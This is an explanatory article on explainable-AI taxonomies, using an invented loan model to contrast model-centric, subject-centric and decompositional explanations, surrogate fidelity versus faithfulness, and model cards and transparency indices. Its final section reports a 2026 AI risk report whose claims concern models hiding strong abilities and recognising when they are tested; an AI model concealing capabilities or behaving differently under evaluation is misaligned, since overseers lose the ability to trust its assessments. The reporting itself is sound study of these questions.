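# Explainable AI taxonomies: model-centric, subject-centric and decompositive explanations

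## What there is to explain in an automated decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. Much of it concerns decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or who can await trial at home. Legal writers also study it, and one of their classifications divides the methods into model-centric, subject-centric and decompositional (or "decompositive") approaches. The classification is easier to follow once the parts of an automated decision are clear, because people who ask for an explanation of "the decision" can mean several different things.

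### How a trained model reaches an output

Older decision software followed rules that people had written down. A fraud detector of this kind turned card transactions into a warning by steps that a programmer could read back. Machine learning replaces the written steps with a search. In its most common form, which Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), describe for lawyers, a developer gathers past cases. Each case has a row of characteristics, like a row in a spreadsheet, and a known outcome: the borrower repaid, or did not. These cases are the training data. A learning algorithm then looks for a function that gets from the characteristics to the outcomes with as little error as possible. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the task as

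h* = arg min (over h in H) of (1/n) Σ S(h(xₖ), yₖ)

Here xₖ is the row for past case k, yₖ is its outcome, n is the number of cases, S is a measure of error, and H is the set of functions the developer is willing to consider. The solution h*, which in practice is usually approximate, is the trained model. The learning algorithm is then finished, and the model takes a new row as input and returns an output. A query consists of submitting an input and reading the output.

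This procedure does not require anyone to understand h*. Edwards and Veale note that developers evaluate and improve a complex model by measuring its performance rather than examining its structure. A lender could run such a model for years and know its error rate well without being able to state its logic.

### An invented loan model

Suppose a lender has fitted a very small model to its past loans. The inputs are the applicant's income i and debt d, both in thousands, and t, the number of years at the current address. The model computes a margin:

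margin = i − 2d − T, where T is 20 if t is at least 2, and 30 otherwise

The system approves the loan if the margin is zero or more. It weighs debt twice as heavily as income and sets a higher threshold for people who moved recently. It rejects two applicants, Ana and Ben.

| | Income i | Debt d | Years at address t | T | Margin | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 15 | 5 | 20 | −10 | refuse |
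| Ben | 50 | 12 | 1 | 30 | −4 | refuse |

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output flips. One part of it here is the set of points where the margin is exactly zero. The other is the two-year mark for applicants whose i − 2d is at least 20 and below 30, where T drops from 30 to 20 and a refusal becomes an approval. The boundary can be drawn when there are three inputs, but not when there are several hundred, even though it still exists.

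The lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have lived at their address for less than two years. For 200 of the 1,000, i − 2d is at least 20 and below 30, the range where time at the address determines the decision. Of those 200, 20 have lived at their address for less than two years. The public cannot see the formula. Ana and Ben know what they wrote on the form and what the lender decided.

Real credit models are bigger than this but often have a similar structure. Logistic regression adds up weighted characteristics and converts the total into a probability. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) report in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* that it became the industry's default by the 1990s and still is in regulated retail lending. Supervisors like it because each weight corresponds to a risk factor they can audit.

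### Two kinds of black box

People call a model a black box when they cannot tell how it gets from input to output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for this. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. The loan model is a black box only because its owner keeps the formula secret, since anyone who saw it could work through it on paper.

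Researchers often have all of a neural network's weights, its internal numbers, but still can't follow a prediction that takes millions of multiplications. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls this condition "opacity". A white box, a model fully open to inspection, can therefore still be opaque, and disclosing a secret model doesn't make its predictions easier to follow.

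Lenders have a motive to keep their models secret. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) worry that a rival with enough queries can train a copy of a confidential model that performs almost as well, and that explaining each refusal would speed up the copying. They want models that a company's staff can understand but its customers cannot reconstruct, as with the invented lender's model.

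### The output and the decision

A model's output is a number or a label, which is different from an organisation's decision to refuse a loan. In the invented example the two coincide because the lender follows the output automatically, but in other cases they may differ. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, treats the prediction model as one part of a larger workflow that also covers how reliable the predicted probability is and what other evidence bears on the case.

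An explanation of a model's output may miss the reason for the decision. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Even an accurate explanation of the score would not show how a judge combined the two. Errors can also enter before the model runs, so that it correctly processes incorrect data. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake.

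The opposite danger is that a human signs the decision but in effect only accepts the machine's output. Edwards and Veale quote a 1992 European Commission document on the machine's apparently objective result, "to which a human decision-maker may attach too much weight".

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A developer who wants an understandable model can restrict H, in the notation above, from the start to functions that a person can follow, such as short decision trees, brief lists of if-then rules, or sums with few terms. Alternatively, the developer can train whatever model predicts best and apply a second procedure later to explain it. Researchers call the first approach intrinsically interpretable (or "ante-hoc") and the second post-hoc.

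Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, give the usual argument for the first kind, which is that the explanation represents the model's logic exactly, whereas a post-hoc method only approximates it. Rudin further argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original model everywhere would be the original, making the black box unnecessary. This argument has force against complicated models but not against merely secret ones, because the lender in the example already has a perfect explanation and declines to publish it.

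"Interpretable by design" is also a label that developers give their own systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that it remains a claim until somebody has checked it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words of the input more than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation. Even simple models are not always clearly interpretable. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that a regression with hundreds of terms is readable only term by term, and that the weights of a logistic regression need further processing before they mean much.

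Researchers disagree about whether making models readable makes them less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as lenders' data. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the results and repair the data brought much larger gains. Results on credit data support her claim less well. They are usually measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, where 0.5 is chance. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles, models that combine many smaller ones, gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. In their own tests, a boosted ensemble of trees beat logistic regression by about 0.056 on Taiwanese card data, but by only about 0.019 on East African survey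 data, where the task was to predict who owns a bank account.

These results do not flatly contradict Rudin, who allows for repeated reworking of the data and for newer readable models than logistic regression. Billa and colleagues cite one comparison of such newer models as strong evidence against a necessary trade-off. But *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles performed better, though by a limited margin. The loss in accuracy from using a readable model seems to vary with the dataset, and a lender who cites it to justify an opaque model ought to have measured it.

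### The whole model or one output

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local one covers a single input and its output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes this as the difference between how a trained model functions in general and how it behaved in a particular case.

A global account and a local account cannot replace each other. A global account of the loan model would include the higher bar for recent movers, but it would not show that this rule decided Ben's case and had no bearing on Ana's. A local account of Ana's refusal might never mention addresses, and a reader who generalised from it would get the model wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues think this second mistake is built into much of the field, because most current methods will at best be reliable locally and misleading globally,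 and the people who receive the explanations seldom learn where they stop being reliable.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Many post-hoc explanations take the form of a surrogate, a simpler model that somebody trains to imitate the original. One obvious test of a surrogate is how often it agrees. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines fidelity for yes-or-no outputs as

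F = (1/n) Σ 1[original's output for case k = surrogate's output for case k]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Fidelity is therefore the share of cases on which the two models give the same output, and anyone who can query the original can compute it.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) emphasises that the fidelity figure depends on which cases are used to calculate it. A surrogate that ignored addresses and approved everyone with i − 2d of at least 20 would agree with the lender's model on nearly all of the 1,000 applicants, but would predict the wrong decision for Ben. Fidelity is also different from accuracy about the world. In the experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely tracked a neural network's outputs but predicted the real outcomes worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly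 on the data.

Faithfulness is a different property, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Some authors use the two words interchangeably, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) records, but an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without reflecting how the model produced them. Rudin uses COMPAS as an example. Models that predict re-arrest typically use age and criminal history, and in the US data both correlate with race. A surrogate that used race could therefore reproduce most of the outputs of a model that does not use it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin thinks this inference was mistaken. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations.

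Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption needed to infer shared reasoning from matching predictions, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Without it, high fidelity proves little about a surrogate's reasoning, though poor fidelity still counts against the surrogate. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared models' agreement on answers with their agreement on reasons. They gave eleven language models 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards yes. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the leaning changed. Across pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the leanings and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions, where 1 would be perfect linear agreement.

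Part of that gap is an artefact of pooling all the questions. Two models that are usually right will favour the same answer on most questions, whatever their reasons, and when Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions both models had answered correctly, the gap could reverse. The models were also built independently, and a surrogate trained to imitate another model might do better or worse. The experiment still gives good grounds for not assuming that models that give the same answers have the same reasons.

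A third property, plausibility, is how convincing an explanation is to people, and Jacovi and Goldberg want it kept separate from tests of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results still vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, for which model and which inputs, rather than searching for strictly faithful explanations. The loan model does not have this problem, since one can check any explanation against its formula.

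A faithful explanation may also be partial. A lender's rule might refuse everyone with income below 5,000. Under the definition of Zhong and colleagues, the lender could faithfully tell a young applicant that the reason was "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under", because the rule refuses everyone who fits that description. This explanation reveals only part of the rule, but the applicant could easily conclude that age affected the decision.

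### Who is asking

Ben probably wants to know whether he was treated fairly and what to do differently next time, which are the questions Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute to people affected by a decision. He may also want to know why the lender holds a recent move against anyone, which the formula does not explain. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 lay people who had to decide whether to adopt one of two systems, an employment predictor or a health wristband for elderly care. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. They were assessing a system in advance and had not just been refused by one, but a refusal would probably not make people less curious about motives.

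The lender wants to know whether the model works as intended and where it fails. It also wants to tell Ben as little as possible, for the reasons Zhong and colleagues give.

A regulator cares more about the 100 recent movers as a group than about Ben, and wants to know whether time at an address is a proxy for something the law protects. It may also ask who can get a proper explanation. Kanziga and colleagues studied a hybrid model that adds an opaque correction to a readable score, and measured how much of each person's prediction came from the correction. In the East African data, rural people were more likely than urban people to fall in the mostly opaque region, by 18 percentage points, and people with at most primary education were more likely than the better educated to do so, by 32 points.

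A court gets involved after a decision is disputed, and it needs to know what happened in one case on one date, including what the lender's staff did with the model's output. The model may not have been built with explanation in mind. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore favours after-the-fact methods on this point, because they can still be applied when the dispute arises. But a persuasive, unfaithful explanation also does the most harm in court. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a risk prediction with an explanation attached and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

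## How the three-part classification arose, and where it breaks down

The terms "decompositional" and "pedagogical" come from specialised 1990s computer science research that tried to extract readable rules from neural networks. A basic neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up and turns the sum into an activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. A rule-extraction method takes a trained network and produces rules such as "if x₁ and x₅ are true and x₂ is false, the class is o₁". *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on such methods, dates the first method to 1988, and describes a busy decade, a decline and a recent revival.

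### Rules from neural networks

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the classification that most later surveys followed. They thought that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their results. Their scheme has five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, whether the method carries over to other networks and training procedures, the quality of the rules, and the computing effort. Legal writers later took up only the second dimension, which Andrews and colleagues called translucency and divided into three values.

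A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit in a neural network, then combines them into rules that relate the network's inputs to its outputs. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. An eclectic method uses knowledge of the network's internals to guide that learning, but its rules relate inputs directly to outputs.

The invented loan model can illustrate the difference. Suppose the lender had stored it as a network with three hidden units. Unit A switches on when i − 2d is at least 30, unit B when i − 2d is at least 20, and unit C when t is at least 2. The output unit computes 2A + B + C and approves the loan if the sum is at least 2. A decompositional method derives a rule for the output unit from these weights, "approve if A, or if both B and C". It then substitutes the definitions of the three units to get "approve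 if i − 2d is at least 30, or if it is at least 20 and t is at least 2", which is equivalent to the lender's formula.

A pedagogical method has no access to the units. It submits invented applicants to the model and fits rules to the model's decisions. If few of these applicants combine a recent move with an i − 2d between 20 and 30, the method may miss the two-year rule. An eclectic method might first find from the weights that the network ignores a fourth field on the form, and then vary only the other three. DEDEC, a method from the 1990s, works in this order. According to *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011), it analyses the weights to find which outputs depend on which inputs, then uses that analysis to guide rule learning.

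The example is an easy case for the decompositional method because its units are either on or off. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that decompositional methods assume every hidden and output unit is close to on or off after training, and that most rule-extraction methods suit networks with few layers. The pedagogical approach makes no such assumption about units. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) credits the idea to a 1994 paper by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, which treated rule extraction as a learning task in which the network's outputs serve as the correct answers. Such a method is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model that can be queried.

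*Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the scheme to more types of network and to explanations other than rules. The vocabulary reached lawyers through this paper.

### Two axes in Edwards and Veale

Edwards and Veale cite Tickle and colleagues and apply the terms "decompositional" and "pedagogical" to machine-learning models in general. They add their own distinction between model-centric explanations, which give everyone the same information about a model, and subject-centric explanations, which start from one input record. Computer scientists would call these global and local, but Edwards and Veale avoid "global" because they expect it to confuse people across disciplines. Their concern has some basis, since El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that one early survey called pedagogical methods global and the other two types local, using "local" to refer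 to parts of the network rather than to one person's case. "Model-centric" is also broader than "global" because it covers the motives and context behind a model as well as its computations.

Edwards and Veale state that the two distinctions are independent. One concerns what an explanation focuses on and the other how somebody arrives at it, so they form a two-by-two grid. Edwards and Veale do not draw this grid, but existing methods fill all four cells.

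| | Taking the model apart (decompositional) | Querying the model (pedagogical) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric | importance scores from a random forest | TREPAN |
| Subject-centric | deep Taylor decomposition | LIME |

A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, and its developer can have it score each variable's importance during training. Durham Police in England published such scores for a model that predicts reoffending. TREPAN, by Craven and Shavlik, queries a neural network and fits a single decision tree that imitates it across all inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition traces a network's output for one input back, layer by layer, to the parts of that input. LIME fits a small, readable model to the black box's outputs for inputs close to a single case. Edwards and Veale cite all of these except TREPAN.

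Edwards and Veale valued pedagogical explanations for a legal reason. A company can object that opening its model would reveal a trade secret, but the objection is weaker when the explainer only queries it. If the company already sells query access, an outsider might even build explanations without its consent. Edwards and Veale also thought that nobody could easily use such explanations to rebuild a model of equal performance. That was probably too optimistic, and they cite research in which people with enough money copied commercial models by querying them.

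The grid also leaves out some of what Edwards and Veale count as explanation. Their model-centric information includes the model's purpose, the origin of its training data and the tests its developers ran, all of which come from documentation. One of their subject-centric types shows a person the most similar records in the training data, which requires access to that data. The second axis therefore needs a third value, for explanations that come from documentation or training data.

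### The tree in Deeks

Deeks, in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), took the terms from Edwards and Veale but arranged them as a tree instead of along two axes. Deeks first sets aside models that are readable by design, then divides explanations of all other models into two approaches. A decompositional approach tries to explain or replicate the model's reasoning. An "exogenous" approach instead offers relevant information from outside that reasoning. Only the exogenous branch divides further, into model-centric and subject-centric, which gives the classification its three parts.

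Deeks classifies information about a model's purpose, type, data and performance as model-centric, along with audits of its outcomes. Subject-centric explanations include the characteristics of people who received similar decisions, and counterfactuals, which show how a different input would have changed the output. Decompositional explanations include surrogate models and disclosure of the source code, though Deeks expects disclosure to be unsatisfactory in many cases.

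The tree departs from its source in its treatment of surrogates. Deeks says that a surrogate works from pairs of inputs and outputs without access to the weights, and cites the LIME paper in support. Edwards and Veale call this approach pedagogical and contrast it with the decompositional approach. The footnote supporting Deeks's exogenous branch quotes their remark that pedagogical systems query a model "like an oracle". So the same way of obtaining an explanation appears on both sides of the main division.

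On a charitable reading, Deeks sorts explanations by what they try to describe rather than by how they are obtained. A surrogate is meant to represent the model's reasoning, while a counterfactual describes only what would have changed the result, even if both come from the same queries. Deeks's main example of a surrogate fits this reading. Researchers fitted a decision tree to a black-box model of diabetes risk, and could then follow which factors, such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence, went into its assessments. The reading also explains a small change from Edwards and Veale, who include simplified accounts of a model's overall logic, such as extracted rules, among model-centric explanations. Deeks's model-centric list omits them, and similar material appears in the decompositional category.

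This reading treats what surrogates aim to do as what they achieve. High fidelity does not establish faithfulness, so grouping surrogates with methods that examine the weights overstates what they show about the model. Suppose a court orders a "decompositional" explanation of Ben's refusal. In the 1995 sense, the lender would have to derive the explanation from the formula itself. In Deeks's sense, even the surrogate that ignores addresses and predicts an approval for Ben would satisfy the order.

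A second difficulty arises when Deeks applies the scheme to individual cases before government agencies, suggesting that courts might lead developers to "pursue decompositional approaches, using subject-centric explanations". The combination is sensible, and deep Taylor decomposition is an example. But the tree puts subject-centric explanations in the exogenous branch, so the combination fits only the older grid. Deeks does warn that the discussion of categories is simplified and that the terminology is unsettled.

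From here on, "model-centric" and "subject-centric" describe only the focus of an explanation, as in Edwards and Veale. "Exogenous" keeps Deeks's meaning. "Decompositive" covers any attempt to explain or replicate a model's own reasoning, which is Deeks's broad sense of "decompositional". It includes two distinct activities, query-based reconstruction and internal decomposition. Query-based reconstruction, which Edwards and Veale call pedagogical, trains a simpler model on the original's answers to queries. Internal decomposition explains a model from its weights, units and structure, which is what "decompositional" meant in the 1990s. Either can focus on a whole model or a single case. LIME, for example, produces subject-centric explanations by query-based reconstruction.

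### Before or after the decision

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi divided explanations differently in 2017, while interpreting the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Edwards and Veale report that the three separate explanations of "system functionality", meaning a system's general logic and expected consequences, from explanations of a specific decision, meaning its reasons and individual circumstances. The three add that only the general functionality can be explained before a person's data enter the system, but a later explanation can address what happened to that person.

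Edwards and Veale find the division "moderately sensible" but reject the link with time. A subject-centric explanation needs an input record, but the record can be hypothetical. If the lender offered a trial form, Ben could enter his income of 50, his debt of 12 and one year at his address, and see a refusal. He could then change one year to two and see an approval. This would show him what matters in his case before he applied. Tools that let people try out a credit score online already existed when Edwards and Veale wrote.

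Their objection works for the model's output, but not for every circumstance of a particular decision. A trial run cannot show that a clerk later typed the wrong number of years, or that an employee overrode the result, because evidence of such events exists only after they happen. The timing scheme therefore still has some use when the dispute is about a decision rather than an output.

For a fuller technical taxonomy, Deeks refers to a 2018 survey by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues. In Deeks's summary, the survey separates methods that describe how black boxes work from methods that explain decisions without understanding how the system works. Deeks cites this division in the same footnote as Edwards and Veale's contrast between opening the box and leaving it closed, as support for a single two-way split. But the two divisions differ, since TREPAN describes a network's overall behavior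 without opening it, while Deep Taylor decomposition opens the network to explain one decision. Merging them may be how surrogates came to count as decompositional, because a global surrogate describes how a black box works without opening it.

### The taxonomies of 2025 and 2026

Recent technical papers mostly use separate axes rather than a tree. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on software that analyses tissue images, uses three: stage (readable by design or post-hoc, meaning explained afterwards), type (model-specific or model-agnostic) and scope (local or global). A method's place on one axis does not determine its place on the others, although most methods in pathology are post-hoc, model-specific and local. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds the form of the explanation, such as rules, examples or counterfactuals.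 *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) also separates what a method returns from how it computes it.

The 1995 scheme partly survives in these axes. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare translucency with the modern division into model-specific and model-agnostic methods. The match is inexact, because an eclectic method needs the network's internals and so counts simply as model-specific. They are less consistent about portability, another 1995 dimension, which they compare to the stage of a method in one place and to its type in another.

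Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, use four axes: scope, model specificity, operating cost and focus. Focus separates behavioural methods, which explain how inputs influence outputs, from mechanistic methods, which are meant to uncover the internal structures that produce the outputs. This resembles the distinction between pedagogical and decompositional explanations, but the two schemes classify gradient-based attribution differently. Such a method uses a network's weights to calculate how the output would respond to small changes in each input. Edwards and Veale would have to call it decompositional because it needs the network's internals, whereas Dhar and colleagues call it behavioural because it describes a relation between inputs and outputs.

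Their distinction therefore captures something that classifying methods by access to the model does not. It also classes surrogates as behavioural, which is more cautious than Deeks's classification. But it is harder to apply consistently. Dhar and colleagues give SHAP, a method that divides one output among the inputs, as an example of a global method in their text, but group it with local surrogates in a table caption. Both labels have some basis, since SHAP explains single cases and analysts often average its results over many.

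Even the basic vocabulary varies between papers published in the same year. In *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026), "interpretability" means understanding a model's internal mechanisms, and "explainability" covers methods based on input features. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), "explainability" means understanding the model's mechanics, and "interpretability" concerns patterns in the data. Dhar and colleagues don't distinguish between the two terms, which is probably safest.

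### One method under many labels

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that proposed or discussed taxonomies. The selection was not systematic, but the supply was large, with six taxonomies in 2021 alone. The papers shared the distinctions of stage, type and scope. Beyond that, Speith found four ways of building a taxonomy:

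- by functioning, meaning how a method extracts information, for instance by slightly changing the inputs or by exploiting the model's structure;
- by result, such as importance scores, surrogate models or examples;
- by conceptual dimensions, of which one paper listed more than 30;
- by a mixture of these.

The mixed taxonomies cause the most confusion. They typically list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as separate categories, even though one explanation can fit several. For example, a heat map that marks the important regions of a single X-ray is visual and local, and it shows feature relevance. Speith observes that some methods, including LIME, could plausibly go into all four categories, and that most papers with such lists do not discuss the overlap.

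Authors also disagree about where a method belongs when their categories are comparable. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both attribute a neural network's output to its inputs. John McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based, meaning that it works by altering inputs, and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based. Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller instead place Integrated Gradients among the perturbation methods and DeepLIFT among those that exploit the network's structure. Counterfactual explanations appear as "local" in one taxonomy and as "example-based" in another.

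LIME has more labels than most methods. Speith's comparison covers how it is classified by McDermid and colleagues, Plamen Angelov and colleagues, Vaishak Belle and Ioannis Papantonis, and Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo, who sort by output format. The table includes these classifications and those from the schemes above. The 1995 scheme predates LIME, so its entry is based on applying that scheme's definition to LIME.

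| Scheme | Where LIME goes |
|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | pedagogical |
| Edwards and Veale | subject-centric, pedagogical |
| Deeks | decompositional, as a surrogate |
| Dhar and colleagues | local, behavioural, model-agnostic |
| Angelov and colleagues | surrogate model |
| Belle and Papantonis | explanation by simplification |
| McDermid and colleagues | feature importance, perturbation-based |
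| Vilone and Longo | mixed output format |

Much of this disagreement is harmless. "Simplification" and "surrogate model" are two names for one category, as Speith points out. "Surrogate" and "feature importance" both describe LIME correctly, because it builds a surrogate and reports the surrogate's weights as the importance of the features. The conflict between "pedagogical" and "decompositional" is more serious. A reader who knows the older meaning would wrongly conclude from Deeks's label that LIME requires access to the original model's weights, and might think that a company could block LIME's use by keeping those weights secret.

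Speith proposes to keep the shared axes, add functioning, result and output format as further axes, and let a method have several values on one axis. This extends the approach that Edwards and Veale took with two axes. It removes most of the apparent contradictions about LIME but does not settle every case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide an output among the inputs, warns that some of its entries depend on which variant of a method counts as standard. DeepLIFT, for example, has several variants, which may explain part of the disagreement over it. A reliable classification would have to refer to a particular implementation rather than to the method's name.

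### What a developer, a buyer and a court can use

A developer has the model's weights and can choose from every category. Speith recommends a taxonomy based on how methods function for people who want to build new ones, since it shows the ways to get information out of a model. Dhar and colleagues match circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders, two techniques for studying a network's internal parts, only to developers, for finding faults. They expect people affected by decisions to get more from counterfactuals.

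The access axis matters more to a buyer. A bank that rents a credit model and can only send it queries has to rule out every model-specific method, however well it performs elsewhere, unless the contract grants access to the internals. The bank can find this out before it signs, but it then has to choose a form of explanation that its staff can use. Speith suggests a taxonomy by result for that choice. In Speith's view, most people can follow examples and importance scores quickly, while surrogate models suit readers with a solid background in machine learning. The bank would still have to test whether a method explains the particular model it is renting accurately, because no taxonomy can establish that.

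For a court, the axes are mainly useful for asking an expert witness whether an explanation concerns the model or the case, and whether it comes from records, the model's outputs or its internals. An expert who calls an explanation "local" has answered only the first question, and one who calls it "post-hoc" has answered neither. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying explanation methods, similarly objects that the categories in existing taxonomies do not require a record connecting each piece of evidence with what an analyst did to it and what the recipient finally received.

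Such a record would matter to Ben. Dhar and colleagues give LIME and counterfactuals the same labels for scope, focus and specificity. LIME would give him weights for income, debt and time at his address, and the weights would depend on which invented applicants the expert had submitted to the model. A counterfactual could show him that one more year at his address would have been enough for approval. The expert could truthfully describe either to the court as a local, behavioural and model-agnostic explanation of his refusal.

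## Describing the whole model: documentation, importance scores and audits

A model-centric explanation is the same for Ana, Ben and the regulator. Edwards and Veale list five kinds of information it could contain. The lender in the invented example could supply all five while keeping its formula secret.

| Kind of information | What the lender could publish |
|---|---|
| Setup: the purpose, the family of model, the settings chosen before training | The model decides loan applications by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold |
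| Training metadata: what the data contain and where they come from | The dates and branches of the past loans, and how many went to recent movers |
| Performance on unseen data, with breakdowns by subgroup | Error rates for recent movers and for everyone else |
| Estimated general logic: a simplified account of how inputs become outputs | Income helps, debt hurts, a recent move hurts |
| Process: how the developers trained, tested and screened the model | A check on whether time at an address stands in for a protected characteristic |

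The breakdowns matter because an average can hide poor accuracy for a small group. Suppose the model is right about 92% of the 900 settled applicants and 72% of the 100 recent movers. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and a lender that published only this figure would not reveal the gap. Even the breakdown is incomplete, because a lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to. It cannot count the people, like Ben, who would have repaid but were refused, unless it sometimes lends to applicants it would normally turn down.

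Estimated logic can take the form of importance scores, sensitivity analysis or extracted rules, which often come from a global surrogate. Like other post-hoc accounts, it is incomplete. The lender's version is true but leaves out that a recent move makes a difference only when i − 2d is at least 20 and below 30.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Standard forms for this information date from the late 2010s. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a one- to two-page document to accompany each trained model. It covers the model's intended uses, the groups and conditions that might affect its performance, the data behind it, test results broken down by group, and caveats. One sample card, for a smile detector, shows that the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong) was much higher for older men than for other groups.

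*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) does the same for training data and takes its name from the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who made a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it should not be used for. If a second bank wanted to buy the loan model, it could learn from a datasheet that all the past loans came from a single city. It would then have reason to doubt that two years at an address means the same thing among its own customers.

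AI laboratories publish longer documents called system cards, because they cover a whole product, including the filters and instructions around the model. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in 2023. System cards usually report tests for dangerous abilities and describe safeguards. These formats began as voluntary practice, but some laws now require documentation of this sort.

In all these documents, developers describe their own work. If a card lists no weakness for recent movers, the developer may have found none or may never have looked for one.

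### How much developers document

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of model cards, examined 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It describes the cards as they stood in October 2022, so it is now a historical record. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. About three quarters of the cards had any content on training, fewer than one in five had any on limitations or evaluation, and about 2% had any on environmental impact.

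Developers mostly documented what they had done, and far less often how well the model worked or where it failed. The study measured only whether a section had content, not whether the content was accurate. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads afterwards. If that effect is real, developers have some commercial reason to document their models, but less reason to fill in the sections that put users off.

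The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives large companies a score out of 100, with one point for each yes-or-no indicator they meet. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the third edition, from December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release.

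The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in behaviour, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies that disclose little. The spread within one year is better evidence, because all 13 companies faced the same questions. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of them and stay in business. But companies earn index points for disclosing information, whatever it reveals, so a high score does not mean a model is safe or fair.

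### A 2026 risk report and its outside reviewers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a risk report presents an argument for a conclusion about the danger from several. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets rules for the company itself, has separate sections on the contents of these reports, redactions and external review.

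Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of this form. Its section on misalignment, roughly the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, defines its terms and then makes eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that Anthropic has thought of enough ways things could go wrong. The section then lists limitations, including that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Because the claims are separate, critics can accept some and dispute others, which is hard to do with a model card that only fills in headings.

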